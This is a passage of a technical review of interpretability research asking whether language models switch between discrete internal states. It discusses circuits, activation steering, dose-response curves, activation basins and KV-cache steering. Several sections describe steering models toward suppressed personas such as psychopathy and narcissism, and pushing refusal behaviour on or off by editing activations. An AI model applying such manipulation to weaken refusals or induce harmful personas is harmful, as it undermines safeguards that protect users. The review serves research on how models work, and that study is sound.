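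The causal evidence for the Haiku circuit is good but incomplete. Activating the unknown-name latents was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Some of the rest may be in attention. Ferrando and colleagues saw recognition affect attention, and a graph with frozen attention can't show that effect.

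There is less evidence of distinct states. On the Batson question, the effect grew as the researchers activated the known-answer latents more strongly, and Karpathy's name produced an intermediate level of activity. The circuit also has no obvious way to hold its state. An electronic latch keeps its setting because two components inhibit each other, so whichever is on holds the other off. In the circuit Lindsey and colleagues describe, inhibition runs only from recognition to the default. The circuit seems to follow the name in the prompt, and the apology may continue simply because the model has already begun it.

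### Self-repair after an ablation

Circuits also make it harder to test whether a component is necessary. If a researcher removes a component and the behaviour persists, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

Wang and colleagues reported a well-known case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small, an early language model, tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers found attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead.

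Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and a backup adds nothing. If removing the head causes the backup to add 2, the score falls by only 1, and the ablation understates the head's normal contribution by two thirds. This could happen through inhibition, if the head normally suppresses the backup and removing it releases the backup. It could also happen through rescaling, because removing a large vector shortens the residual stream, so the remaining vectors count for more when the next component rescales it.

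Self-repair differs from ordinary redundancy, in which several routes are active from the start. In Haiku, latents specific to Michael Jordan supported the answer "Basketball", and so did a general route that favours naming any sport. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they studied.

A failed ablation is therefore ambiguous. Liu, Li and Wu removed 200 language neurons from Qwen3-4B, and its output language did not change. The neurons may have had no role in determining the language, or other components may have compensated for their removal. Recording how the remaining components respond to the ablation, or removing the suspected backups as well, would help distinguish these cases.

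### Signals that select a task or a step of reasoning

A circuit can also contain a compact signal that selects which of many computations the model performs. Eric Todd and colleagues described such signals in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave models prompts with several solved examples of a task, such as words paired with their antonyms, and used activation patching to find a small number of attention heads that carried information about the task. They then summed these heads' average outputs into a single vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations was often enough to make the rest of the network perform the task on a prompt that contained no examples.

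Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, may depend on a similar division of labour. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or teaches it when to use abilities the base model already has. They trained small SAEs on activations averaged over each sentence of a model's reasoning, which gave 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step per model, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model towards what the reasoning model would write.

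The hybrid combines the two models. When both predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs that token. When they disagree, the reasoning model's most active category determines which vector to add, and the base model produces the token. If the base model solves 40% of a set of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap between the two models.

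The results depended on the type of training. Four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, averaged about 76% recovery on three sets of mathematics problems, with steering on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Four models trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions averaged 11%. QwQ-32B, whose training combined both methods, recovered about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use existing abilities, while imitation gives it new ones.

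The high recovery supports the conclusion about reinforcement learning, but the hybrid gets a lot of help. The reasoning model runs alongside it at every token, and the places where the stronger model would have written something different are useful information in themselves. The low recovery after imitation is weaker evidence, because training may have failed to find the right vectors even if the base model had the abilities. Neither result demonstrates a reasoning switch. The hybrid needs many brief interventions of different kinds at well-chosen moments, and nobody showed that a single setting could turn reasoning on and keep it on.

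### A ramp before the change of category

When people list animals from memory, they tend to name several of one kind, such as farm animals, and then move to another, such as sea animals. Language models do the same. *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) examines what happens inside five models with 2 to 9 billion weights before they change category.

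Leckie and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which translates an intermediate activation into the words it makes the model likely to produce. They counted how many of the 25 strongest words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to change category. Words for the next category, such as "water", became more active as the change approached. Words for other categories did too, but their activity dropped sharply when the change came. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the categories compete and that the winner suppresses the rest. If so, the choice of a new category would also depend on inhibition, though the experiments don't identify the components involved.

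The researchers also looked for a general signal to change category, whatever the new one was. They trained a classifier on the activations at the token before each new animal to predict whether the model would change category, then tested it on categories left out of its training. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier ranked a change above a continuation 72% of the time. The average projection of the activations onto the classifier's direction rose with each animal the model named within a category.

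Steering showed that the direction has a causal effect. Without steering, 29% of the new animals Gemma-2-9B named belonged to a new category. Adding the direction at layer 26 raised this rate to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 7%. Across the models, steering at the most effective layers had significantly more effect than steering in random directions by the same amount, but subtracting the direction had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The selectivity of the effect is doubtful, because in one steered sample Gemma named almost only farm animals and pets, and named cows and goats four times each.

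The ramp suggests that the model's internal state drifts towards a change rather than jumping when the change comes, but averaging over jumps at different points in different lists could also produce a ramp. Suppose the state always jumps from 0 to 1, but does so three animals before the change in a third of the lists, two before in another third, and one before in the rest. The average would climb through 0.33 and 0.67 to 1, although no single list contained an intermediate value. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the values in individual lists cluster at two levels or spread between them.

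The steering results also fit a gradual change. Subtracting and adding the same dose shifted the log-odds by almost equal amounts, from about −0.9 (a rate of 29%) to −2.6 (7%) and 0.8 (70%) respectively. The sigmoid model of Bigelow and colleagues predicts this for a smooth internal quantity. But only three doses were tested, so a jump between them remains possible.

### Six tests for control through a few components

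If a mode depends on several components, a researcher may have to adjust them together. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, selected up to eight components at a time and proposed six tests of the resulting control. Zhang describes the experiments as exploratory. They used small models and few prompts, and each run on refusal used only 20 pairs of instructions. Those runs mostly scored the probabilities of words associated with refusing or complying, without generating full answers.

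| Test | What it asks | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does the intended dose bring the output close to the target? | Refusal: 0 of 48 trials |
| Reversal | Does the opposite push bring back the original behaviour? | Refusal: 0 of 48 trials |
| Dose response | Does the output move steadily with the dose? | Refusal: 48 of 48 trials |
| Feedback | Can a program reach chosen targets by adjusting the dose? | Refusal: 12 to 22 of 40 targets, depending on the method |
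| Preservation | Do unrelated outputs stay the same? | Refusal: 4 of 8 runs with the best method |
| Reuse | Does the intervention work on new prompts? | Humanities questions: 99% recovery with refitted strengths, 2% with everything fixed |

The feedback result is weaker than it looks because ten of the 40 targets needed no intervention. The reuse result shows that the right components can carry over to new prompts even when the right push does not. Much of the success on other tasks also depended on how Zhang chose the push. On held-out multiple-choice questions, two of the three selection methods reached the target in all eight runs when the push's direction came from the pair of prompts being tested, but in none when it was averaged over training examples.

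Refusal passed some of these tests and failed others. Its score rose with every increase in dose, but the intended dose never brought it close to the target, and pushing in the opposite direction never restored compliance. The dose-response test also can't distinguish a switch from a gradual control, because its rank correlation checks only whether a larger dose gives a higher score. A steady climb and a sudden jump would both get the highest possible correlation.

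## How behaviour responds as an internal setting is turned up

A dose-response curve plots how often a model shows a behaviour against the strength of an intervention. Researchers often call a steep curve a threshold or a phase transition, which suggests that the network has jumped between two internal states. The sigmoid model of Bigelow and colleagues can also explain a steep curve as the result of a quantity that rises evenly, and it predicts where the apparent jump will occur.

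### Examples and steering on one scale

The full belief-dynamics model spells out how much steering and examples in the prompt each add to the log-odds of a concept, such as a persona. Its final formula is

log-odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering dose and N is the number of examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. The researchers fit the other four values to data: b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α determine how much the examples count.

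The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the concept is a direction, adding m times that direction moves every activation equally far along it, so the log-odds shift by the same amount for every prompt. The examples term would be proportional to N, the number of examples, if every example counted equally. Earlier work found that later examples add less, so the model multiplies N by a discount, N^(−α), which gives N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence.

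The persona becomes more likely than its alternative when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the sum to zero gives γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), so the crossover comes at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Take the invented values a = 1, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* is (6/1.5)², or 16 examples. A dose of 2 lowers it to (4/1.5)², or about 7, and a dose of −2 raises it to (8/1.5)², or about 28. At doses above 6, a·m + b is positive and the model prefers the persona without any examples. The same values give these probabilities for the persona's answer:

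| Examples | Dose −2 | Dose 0 | Dose +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is continuous, but without steering, the probability rises from 0.15 to 0.92 between 8 and 32 examples, and under greedy decoding the answer switches at about 16.

### The persona questionnaires

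Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on questionnaires for five personas that chat training normally suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 statements, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say each one. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model can't score well by always answering "Yes". They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model's scores.

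The researchers tested 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and steered with a difference in means at the layer where it worked best (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). For each combination of dose and number of examples, they averaged the probability over 100 randomly drawn prompts. They fitted the four constants for each persona and model, leaving out a few neighbouring doses at a time and predicting the results there.

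| Model | Correlation at held-out doses | Correlation for crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also worked well for Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which took on the personas after only a few examples. It worked less well for traits the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science (0.87).

These are good fits for four constants, although the test is fairly easy. Most held-out doses lie between doses used in the fit, and many data points sit on a plateau near a probability of 1, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. The researchers tested 33 doses between −10 and 10 but fitted only the 29 left after dropping ±5 and ±10.

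At large doses this pattern breaks down, and the probability of the persona's answer drifts towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. A result proved by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* would explain this. As the dose grows without limit, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the model's output stops depending on the prompt. A model that gives the same answer to every statement matches the persona on exactly half of a balanced questionnaire. The return to 0.5 would then mean that the model's answers no longer depend on the question, rather than that the model is split between two personas.

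Another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear response to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it may represent the concept non-linearly, or that their method failed to find the right vector. They also list the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation. An appendix adds a task with three possible answers, in which the model has to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. The correlation there was 0.96, but the steering was still between two alternatives, normal and swapped labelling, so the formula remains untested on a choice among several concepts.

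### Steep curves and curves that turn back

*The Ignition Index* (2026) uses the steepness of a response curve to measure how discrete the underlying state is. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious through a sudden, self-sustaining burst of brain activity called ignition. The paper models the probability of ignition as the logistic function σ(β(s − s₀)), where s is the strength of the stimulus and β sets the steepness, and takes a large β to mean that ignition is all-or-none. But the log-odds in this formula are linear in s, so a graded quantity would produce data that fit it perfectly, whether β was 2 or 200.

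A response that reverses looks like better evidence of separate states, but linear scores can produce that too. Suppose a model chooses among three words, whose scores at dose m are

- 4 for "fine",
- 3 + m for "happy", and
- −1 + 2m for "ecstatic".

Under greedy decoding, the model writes "fine" up to a dose of 1, "happy" between 1 and 4, and "ecstatic" above 4. The probability of "happy" rises from 0.27 at a dose of 0 to 0.67 at a dose of 2, then falls to 0.02 at a dose of 8. The output appears to have three distinct modes with sharp boundaries, although each word's score changes linearly with the dose.

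In a simplified model of steering, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words behave like "happy", with a probability that rises to a peak and then falls as the dose increases. Words that belong to the target concept peak at higher doses than words that don't. The combined probability of all the concept's words still follows a smooth S-shaped curve. They checked these predictions on eleven language models, using concepts such as joy and evil. At each dose, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped. In the exceptions, the most likely next token was sometimes a punctuation mark, and the text broke down before the concept could become established.

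*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits and found three patterns of response as the steering got stronger. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily until the output collapsed. Steering for persistence or caution about risk only weakened the model's usual behaviour, without replacing it with another. For eagerness to use tools, the output got worse at medium strengths and settled into a new, stable form at high strengths. Neither the length of the vector nor the depth of the layer predicted which pattern a trait would follow.

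The paper calls the tool-use curve a phase transition. The label describes the output, and three competing scores could produce a similar reversal. The reversal may also come from the model's design as a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward parts. A small push can change which parts the router picks, creating a jump inside the network. Recording the router's choices at each dose would show whether they change at the same dose as the behaviour.

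### What an average can hide

The success of the belief-dynamics formula does not prove that the internal quantity is smooth either, because the formula predicts averages over 100 prompts, and averages can hide jumps. Averaging might also hide jumps in the ramp that Leckie and colleagues found before a change of category. Suppose every prompt had a true switch that flipped at its own dose. If 12 of 100 prompts had flipped by a dose of −2, 50 by 0 and 88 by 2, the averages would be 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The formula, which has no switch, gives the same values for 16 examples in the first table.

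Neuroscientists face the same problem with ignition. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) points out that a graded response and a mixture of weak and strong responses can have the same mean. The theory predicts how the responses are distributed. Near the threshold, repeated presentations of one stimulus should produce some strong responses and some weak ones, with few in between.

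This test needs adapting for a language model, which computes essentially the same activations each time it reads the same prompt. Researchers could follow a single prompt while raising the dose in very small steps. This is cleaner than using many rewordings of the prompt, because the rewordings may start from different log-odds, which alone would spread out the results. On the belief-dynamics account, the log-odds should climb at a constant rate as the dose rises. If the activation sits in a basin, they should stay nearly flat over a range of doses and then rise quickly. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* attributes some steering failures to pushes that stop short of a basin or overshoot it.

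Two peaks in an internal quantity's values are evidence of a switch only if the inputs don't already fall into two groups. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) recorded a Llama model's neurons on news stories about different topics. A neuron's activations formed a single bell-shaped hump for each topic, and the humps overlapped little in the neurons most relevant to a topic. Pooling two topics could therefore produce two peaks even in a neuron that responds gradually. One neuron does seem to respond gradually. Typical technology stories produced activations near the middle of its hump, and stories that mixed technology with business produced them near the upper edge.

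Sorting by outcome can also create a gap between averages. The *Audit* warns that brain activity averaged by what people report seeing can show a step even when the underlying process is graded. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model answers in Chinese whenever the quantity is positive. The average is then 0.5 for Chinese answers and −0.5 for English ones, even though the values themselves have no gap. A large difference in means therefore doesn't show whether the model has distinct states.

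### Different thresholds on the way up and down

A stiff light switch needs a firm push to turn on, then stays on until someone pushes it firmly the other way. A system has hysteresis if its threshold is different when the setting is turned up than when it is turned down. Between the two thresholds, the system's state depends on its history, which a smooth curve without memory can't reproduce.

A single pass through a transformer computes its output from only the text and the current dose, so earlier doses have no effect. Hysteresis therefore requires feedback, in which the output affects the next step. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, shows that the networks he studied that aren't mixtures of experts are also smooth functions of their input, so their output can change steeply but not discontinuously.

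In the simplest case, a behaviour with probability q encourages itself:

q = σ(g·q + u)

where u is an outside push and g is the strength of the feedback. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) proves for an equation of this kind that two stable states appear once the feedback exceeds 4. The number comes from the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4. Below a g of 4, a small rise in q feeds back as a smaller one and dies out.

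With g = 8, as the push u rises, q stays low until u reaches about −2.9, then jumps. As u falls again, q stays high until u reaches about −5.1. At u = −4, q can rest at 0.02 or 0.98, depending on the system's history. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) derives the same kind of hysteresis loop for a router that increasingly favours the expert it already uses, although this is a calculation and not a measurement on a real model. The belief-dynamics formula has no term like g·q, so it gives a single probability for each combination of dose and examples.

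Long answers create feedback because a model reads what it has already written, and those words can act as further examples of a persona or a language. Liu used this to explain why a model kept writing Chinese after he stopped pushing on a single neuron. He attributed the persistence to the text already written, not to a setting inside the network.

He also bases an argument on how long the switch takes. As the alignment rose from 0.20 to 0.28, the number of tokens before half of the answers had turned to Chinese fell from 96 to 24, 8, 3 and finally 1. He takes the long delays near the threshold as a sign of a gradual transition rather than a switch with hysteresis. But a system with hysteresis also shows delays near the point where it jumps, which is where its current state vanishes. Jones predicted such delays in his own experiments from the model's derivatives, and his predictions were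 within one step of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases.

Liu's figures can be read more simply, without a held state. If every token had the same independent chance of starting the Chinese text, the five times would correspond to chances of about 0.7%, 2.8%, 8.3%, 21% and 50%. In log-odds these are −4.9, −3.5, −2.4, −1.3 and 0, which would lie close to a straight line if the five alignments were evenly spaced. The calculation is rough, and real tokens are not independent, but it shows that the delays are compatible with the smooth quantity that Bigelow and colleagues propose.

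A slow response can produce a loop that looks like hysteresis. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave a language-model agent a stored variable for its mood, then compared the path of its emotional tone on the way down with the path on the way back up. The area between the paths was zero without the variable, 4.36 with a simple version, and 21.19 with the version with the most inertia. A variable that lags behind its input still traces two paths, even though it has only one resting value for any given input. If the experimenter changes the input more slowly, a loop caused by lag shrinks, while one caused by two stable states remains.

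Researchers also have to separate lasting changes from passing ones. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies how inserted text disturbs models that repeatedly process their own output. It counts a switch if the final text falls into a different group from the comparison run's, but counts a "persistent escape" only if the change lasts after the insertion. Without this distinction, ordinary variation between runs could be mistaken for a change of state.

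The clearest case of two stable states under steering comes from Jones's experiments, which use a continuous signal in place of ordinary text. His loop keeps the prompt fixed and feeds back to the model a blend of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, rather than a single chosen token. He steered Qwen2.5-0.5B along a direction that separates philosophical sentences from everyday ones, mostly at strengths of 6 to 8% of the residual stream's typical length. The loop settled into a repeating text or wandered chaotically, depending on the steering strength and on the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread.

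Jones proved that two repeating patterns are both stable at one combination of dose and temperature, one that repeats every two steps and one that repeats every three. The loop's starting point determines which pattern it settles into. A smooth network can therefore have distinct states once its output feeds back into it. Jones cautions that the proof does not carry over to a chatbot that switches language in the middle of an answer, because ordinary generation is a different system in which the text grows with every token.

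## Stable regions in activation space

Researchers can test whether a model's internal states are discrete by moving an activation in small steps and measuring how much the later layers' outputs change. If the activation sits in a stable region, or basin, those outputs should barely change until it crosses the region's boundary. This test gives more direct evidence than a steep curve of behaviour against intervention strength, which can't show whether the states are discrete.

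### From one activation to another

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations in GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat stretch, called an activation plateau, was missing when they started from random vectors instead of activations from real text.

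Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between the activations of two real prompts. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". If A and B are the two activations at the last token after the first layer, the experiment replaces A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measures how far the last layer's activation moves. For three pairs like this in Qwen2-0.5B, the distance stayed almost flat, jumped, and stayed almost flat again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it climbed almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and the similar ones probably share a region.

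The researchers measured the distance before the model turns its scores into probabilities, so the sigmoid at the output can't explain the jump. The difference between the scores of the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve. This difference is the log-odds of one word against the other, and it should have changed at a constant rate if a smooth linear quantity controlled the output. The result is therefore better evidence of a basin than an ordinary dose-response curve, but it concerns single words. After one layer, an activation probably still describes mostly the current token, so the boundary may only separate "very" from "in". When the researchers replaced the activation after layer 7 of a larger model, the curves were smoother but still jumped clearly.

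A single neuron turning on doesn't seem to cause the jump. Feed-forward neurons in these models have gates, whose signs divide activation space into a vast number of small cells. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign in the last layer alone, but the output crossed only one visible boundary.

Training creates the boundaries. In randomly initialised models, the curves for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts were nearly straight. They became steeper as training progressed, and were steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion weights. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma. In the larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller, perhaps because those models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. If so, the regions may be as fine as distinctions between next words,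 and there would be far too many of them to form a short list of modes.

### How layers sharpen a boundary

In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the same effect through GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper from layer to layer. This change depended most on the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement, although earlier layers had a somewhat stronger effect.

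To find the components responsible for the plateaus, the researchers fixed each attention layer's output at its average over all the steps between the two prompts. The plateaus remained, but disappeared when the researchers did the same to the feed-forward layers. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without the usual rescaling of the residual stream, so that step isn't essential.

This gradual sharpening explains how a smooth network can behave almost like a switch. Suppose an activation's position between two prompts is s, from 0 to 1, and each layer changes it to 3s² − 2s³. Starting points of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.35 and 0.65 after one layer, and 0.03 and 0.97 after five. Each layer's change is smooth, but together the layers push almost every starting point towards 0 or 1.

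### Error correction that favours feature directions

Superposition is one possible reason for plateaus, because later layers that compute with overlapping features need to suppress the interference while still responding to real features. But plateaus alone are weak evidence for this kind of error correction. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report pointed out that any network that predicts well and isn't oversensitive to small changes in its input should have them.

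Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a more specific prediction, that a push along one feature direction should break the plateau sooner than an equally large push along a mixture of two. They rotated activations at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer's activation had shifted by a set amount. They did this for two directions, such as wealth and gender, and for mixtures of them. The results closely fit the curve

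(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/y₁)ᵖ = 1

where x and y are the pushes along the two directions when a mixture breaks the plateau, and x₁ and y₁ are the pushes needed along each direction alone. They measured each push by the sine of the rotation angle.

When p is 2, the curve is an ellipse and the pure directions have no special status in the later layers compared with their mixtures. As p grows, the curve bulges outwards towards a rectangle. In the rectangle, each direction has its own threshold, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when it reaches one of them. If x₁ and y₁ are both 1 and p is 2.3, an equal mixture breaks the plateau at 0.74 along each direction. Its total length is then 1.05, about 5% longer than the push needed along either direction alone.

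The exponent matters more when noise is spread over many features. A push of length 1 along one direction contributes 1 to a sum of pth powers. If the same push is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, it is 0.1 along each and contributes 100 × 0.1ᵖ, which is 1 for p = 2, 0.5 for p = 2.3 and 0.1 for p = 3. When p is 2, layers that are equally sensitive to all these directions therefore respond as strongly to diffuse noise as to one real feature of the same size. An exponent of 2 also allows no more independent sensitivities than the activation has dimensions, so it can't favour the larger number of features that superposition requires.

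These are the average exponents for Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Difference in means between matched prompts | 2.42 |
| Frequently active SAE latents | 2.28 |
| Directions found by maximising their effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Average differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The fourth row is the most demanding control, because the researchers built its directions in the same way as those in the first row, but without a shared concept. This control was needed because Heimersheim's 2024 report had also found that directions between real activations were unusually sensitive, and he later wrote that differences in the baselines might explain much of that result. The 2026 finding for matched prompts held in five other models, and p fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions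 towards random ones.

The preference for pure directions is real but modest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent p is probably higher, since their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions, but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They also caution that a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, because a preliminary search for high-p directions found some that didn't behave like features. Nor is a high exponent enough to show that a model has switches, because p describes the shape of a plateau's edge, not its steepness. A model could have p well above 2 and still respond gradually.

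### Circular paths and barriers

Researchers from Goodfire and five universities looked at the regions themselves in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew a circle through an activation x, centred on the origin:

γ(θ) = |x|(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1, u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to x, and θ is the angle travelled from x. Every point on the circle has the same length as x, so only the direction changes. The researchers passed the circle through one or more layers and calculated the speed of the resulting path, meaning how far the output moves for a small change in θ.

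If one degree of rotation moves the output by 1 unit near x and by 5 units further round the circle, the layers stretch the second part five times as much. A part of the circle where the output changes slowly is a candidate basin, and a part where it changes quickly between two slow parts is a barrier. On circles through a single activation, the output changed slowly near the activation and fastest about 90 degrees away on either side.

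Circles through two activations were more informative. When both activations came from real text and passed through several layers, each had its own slow stretch, with a barrier between them. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually shared a single slow stretch. Barrier height distinguished a natural pair from a synthetic pair between 94% and more than 99% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) had similarly found that activations assembled from SAE latents lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

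In the basin study, natural activations generally grew slightly longer as they passed through a layer, while synthetic ones often shrank. After several more layers, the synthetic activations grew at rates closer to those of natural ones. The researchers interpret this as error correction that moves activations into more natural regions, although two activations can grow at the same rate without being in the same region.

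The speed measurements mainly show that there is less stretching around an activation than elsewhere on the circle. This doesn't establish that nearby points move closer together, as the word "basin" suggests, because the differences between them may still grow, only more slowly than elsewhere. Barriers also appeared between randomly chosen pairs of natural activations, so a barrier between an English token and a Chinese one is evidence of a language mode only if English tokens on different subjects aren't separated in the same way.

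At layers 16 to 19 of Llama, the researchers mapped a surface defined by the directions from English to Chinese and from English to Greek. Activations from two documents in each language fell into three slow regions, one per language, and the English region was the largest. The languages are separated along those two directions, but each language may be divided into many smaller regions along other directions.

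### Choosing the dose by the basin

If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, the best steering strength should depend on where the activation starts. The researchers tested this by steering Llama from English to Chinese at layer 16, along the difference between the two languages' mean activations. For each token, their basin-aware method moves the activation to the slowest point on the Chinese side. The method leaves the activation unchanged if the other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese.

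They compared this with a fixed dose equal to the difference in means, a fixed dose tuned on 1,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, and an "oracle" that tries different doses for each token and keeps the best. The test sets were 10,000 other Wikipedia tokens and 10,000 tokens from other web text. The figures are the shares of next tokens in Chinese script and in other scripts under greedy decoding. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

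| Dose | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other text | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Basin-aware | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basin-aware dose improves on the tuned dose by about 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 on other text, and both gains are statistically significant. It closes about 9% of the gap between the tuned dose and the oracle on Wikipedia, and about 41% on other text.

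This is useful evidence that the shape of activation space predicts how far to push activations. The method chooses each dose from the speed of the path, without using the output, but does slightly better than a dose tuned on outputs. It also transfers better to new text, which would be expected if the tuned dose is specific to Wikipedia.

This gain is too small to establish that crossing into a basin causes the change in language. The smooth account also predicts that different tokens need different doses, because they start with different log-odds of Chinese. A fairer comparison would be with a rule that also sets a dose for each token but ignores the basins, for example by moving every activation to the same position along the Chinese direction. If the basin-aware method beat that rule by a clear margin, the extra gain would be hard to explain without the basins. The experiment also scores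 only the next token, so it doesn't test whether the model would keep writing Chinese.

### One steered token, and the tokens after it

The study's refusal example tracks activations over several tokens. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from a helpful answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one basin, and those from a refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in another. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the first token of the response into the refusal basin. They used a stronger push than is usual when steering every token. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin.

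Activations in an ordinary refusal also lie in that basin, so the model's own words may be enough to keep later tokens there, even though the result looks like a switch that stays where the experimenter sets it. Liu's control for the Chinese neuron would test this by giving the unsteered model the opening words of the steered refusal and checking where its activations fall.

A transformer has only limited ways to carry a state from one token to the next. It starts a new residual stream for each token, and earlier computation reaches that stream through attention. At every layer, attention reads two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, which are stored in a cache. The key affects how much attention the earlier token receives, and the value is the information it passes on. Changing the activations at one token can therefore affect later tokens in two ways, by changing which word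 is generated and by changing the cached keys and values.

Changing a model's stored keys and values (its KV cache) once can be enough to steer later tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) does this after the model has read the prompt, then lets it generate normally. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain that such a change can resemble a prompt because later tokens can attend to the altered activation as they would to an added instruction. They prove that, under certain conditions, altering one existing token's activation gives an attention head exactly the same output as adding a new token to the prompt. The proof covers attention at a single layer with the surrounding activations held fixed, so it doesn't show that the whole model would respond identically.

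Zhu and Zhu also steered four models on five tasks for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering only that token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and it preserved more of the model's general ability. It also influenced the format of final answers that came after long reasoning. The effect therefore persisted in a practical sense, but the reasoning text may have changed too, so the result doesn't separate the two traces.

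### When the visible text stays the same

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found a case that separates them. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30. On one selected prompt it answered 17, but when they raised one neuron's activation just before the answer, it answered 15. Both answers begin with "1", and the intervention had ended before the model processed that digit. The visible text was the same in both runs when the model chose the second digit, so the difference had to come from the cache. Replacing selected cached keys and values with those from the other run transferred part of the effect.

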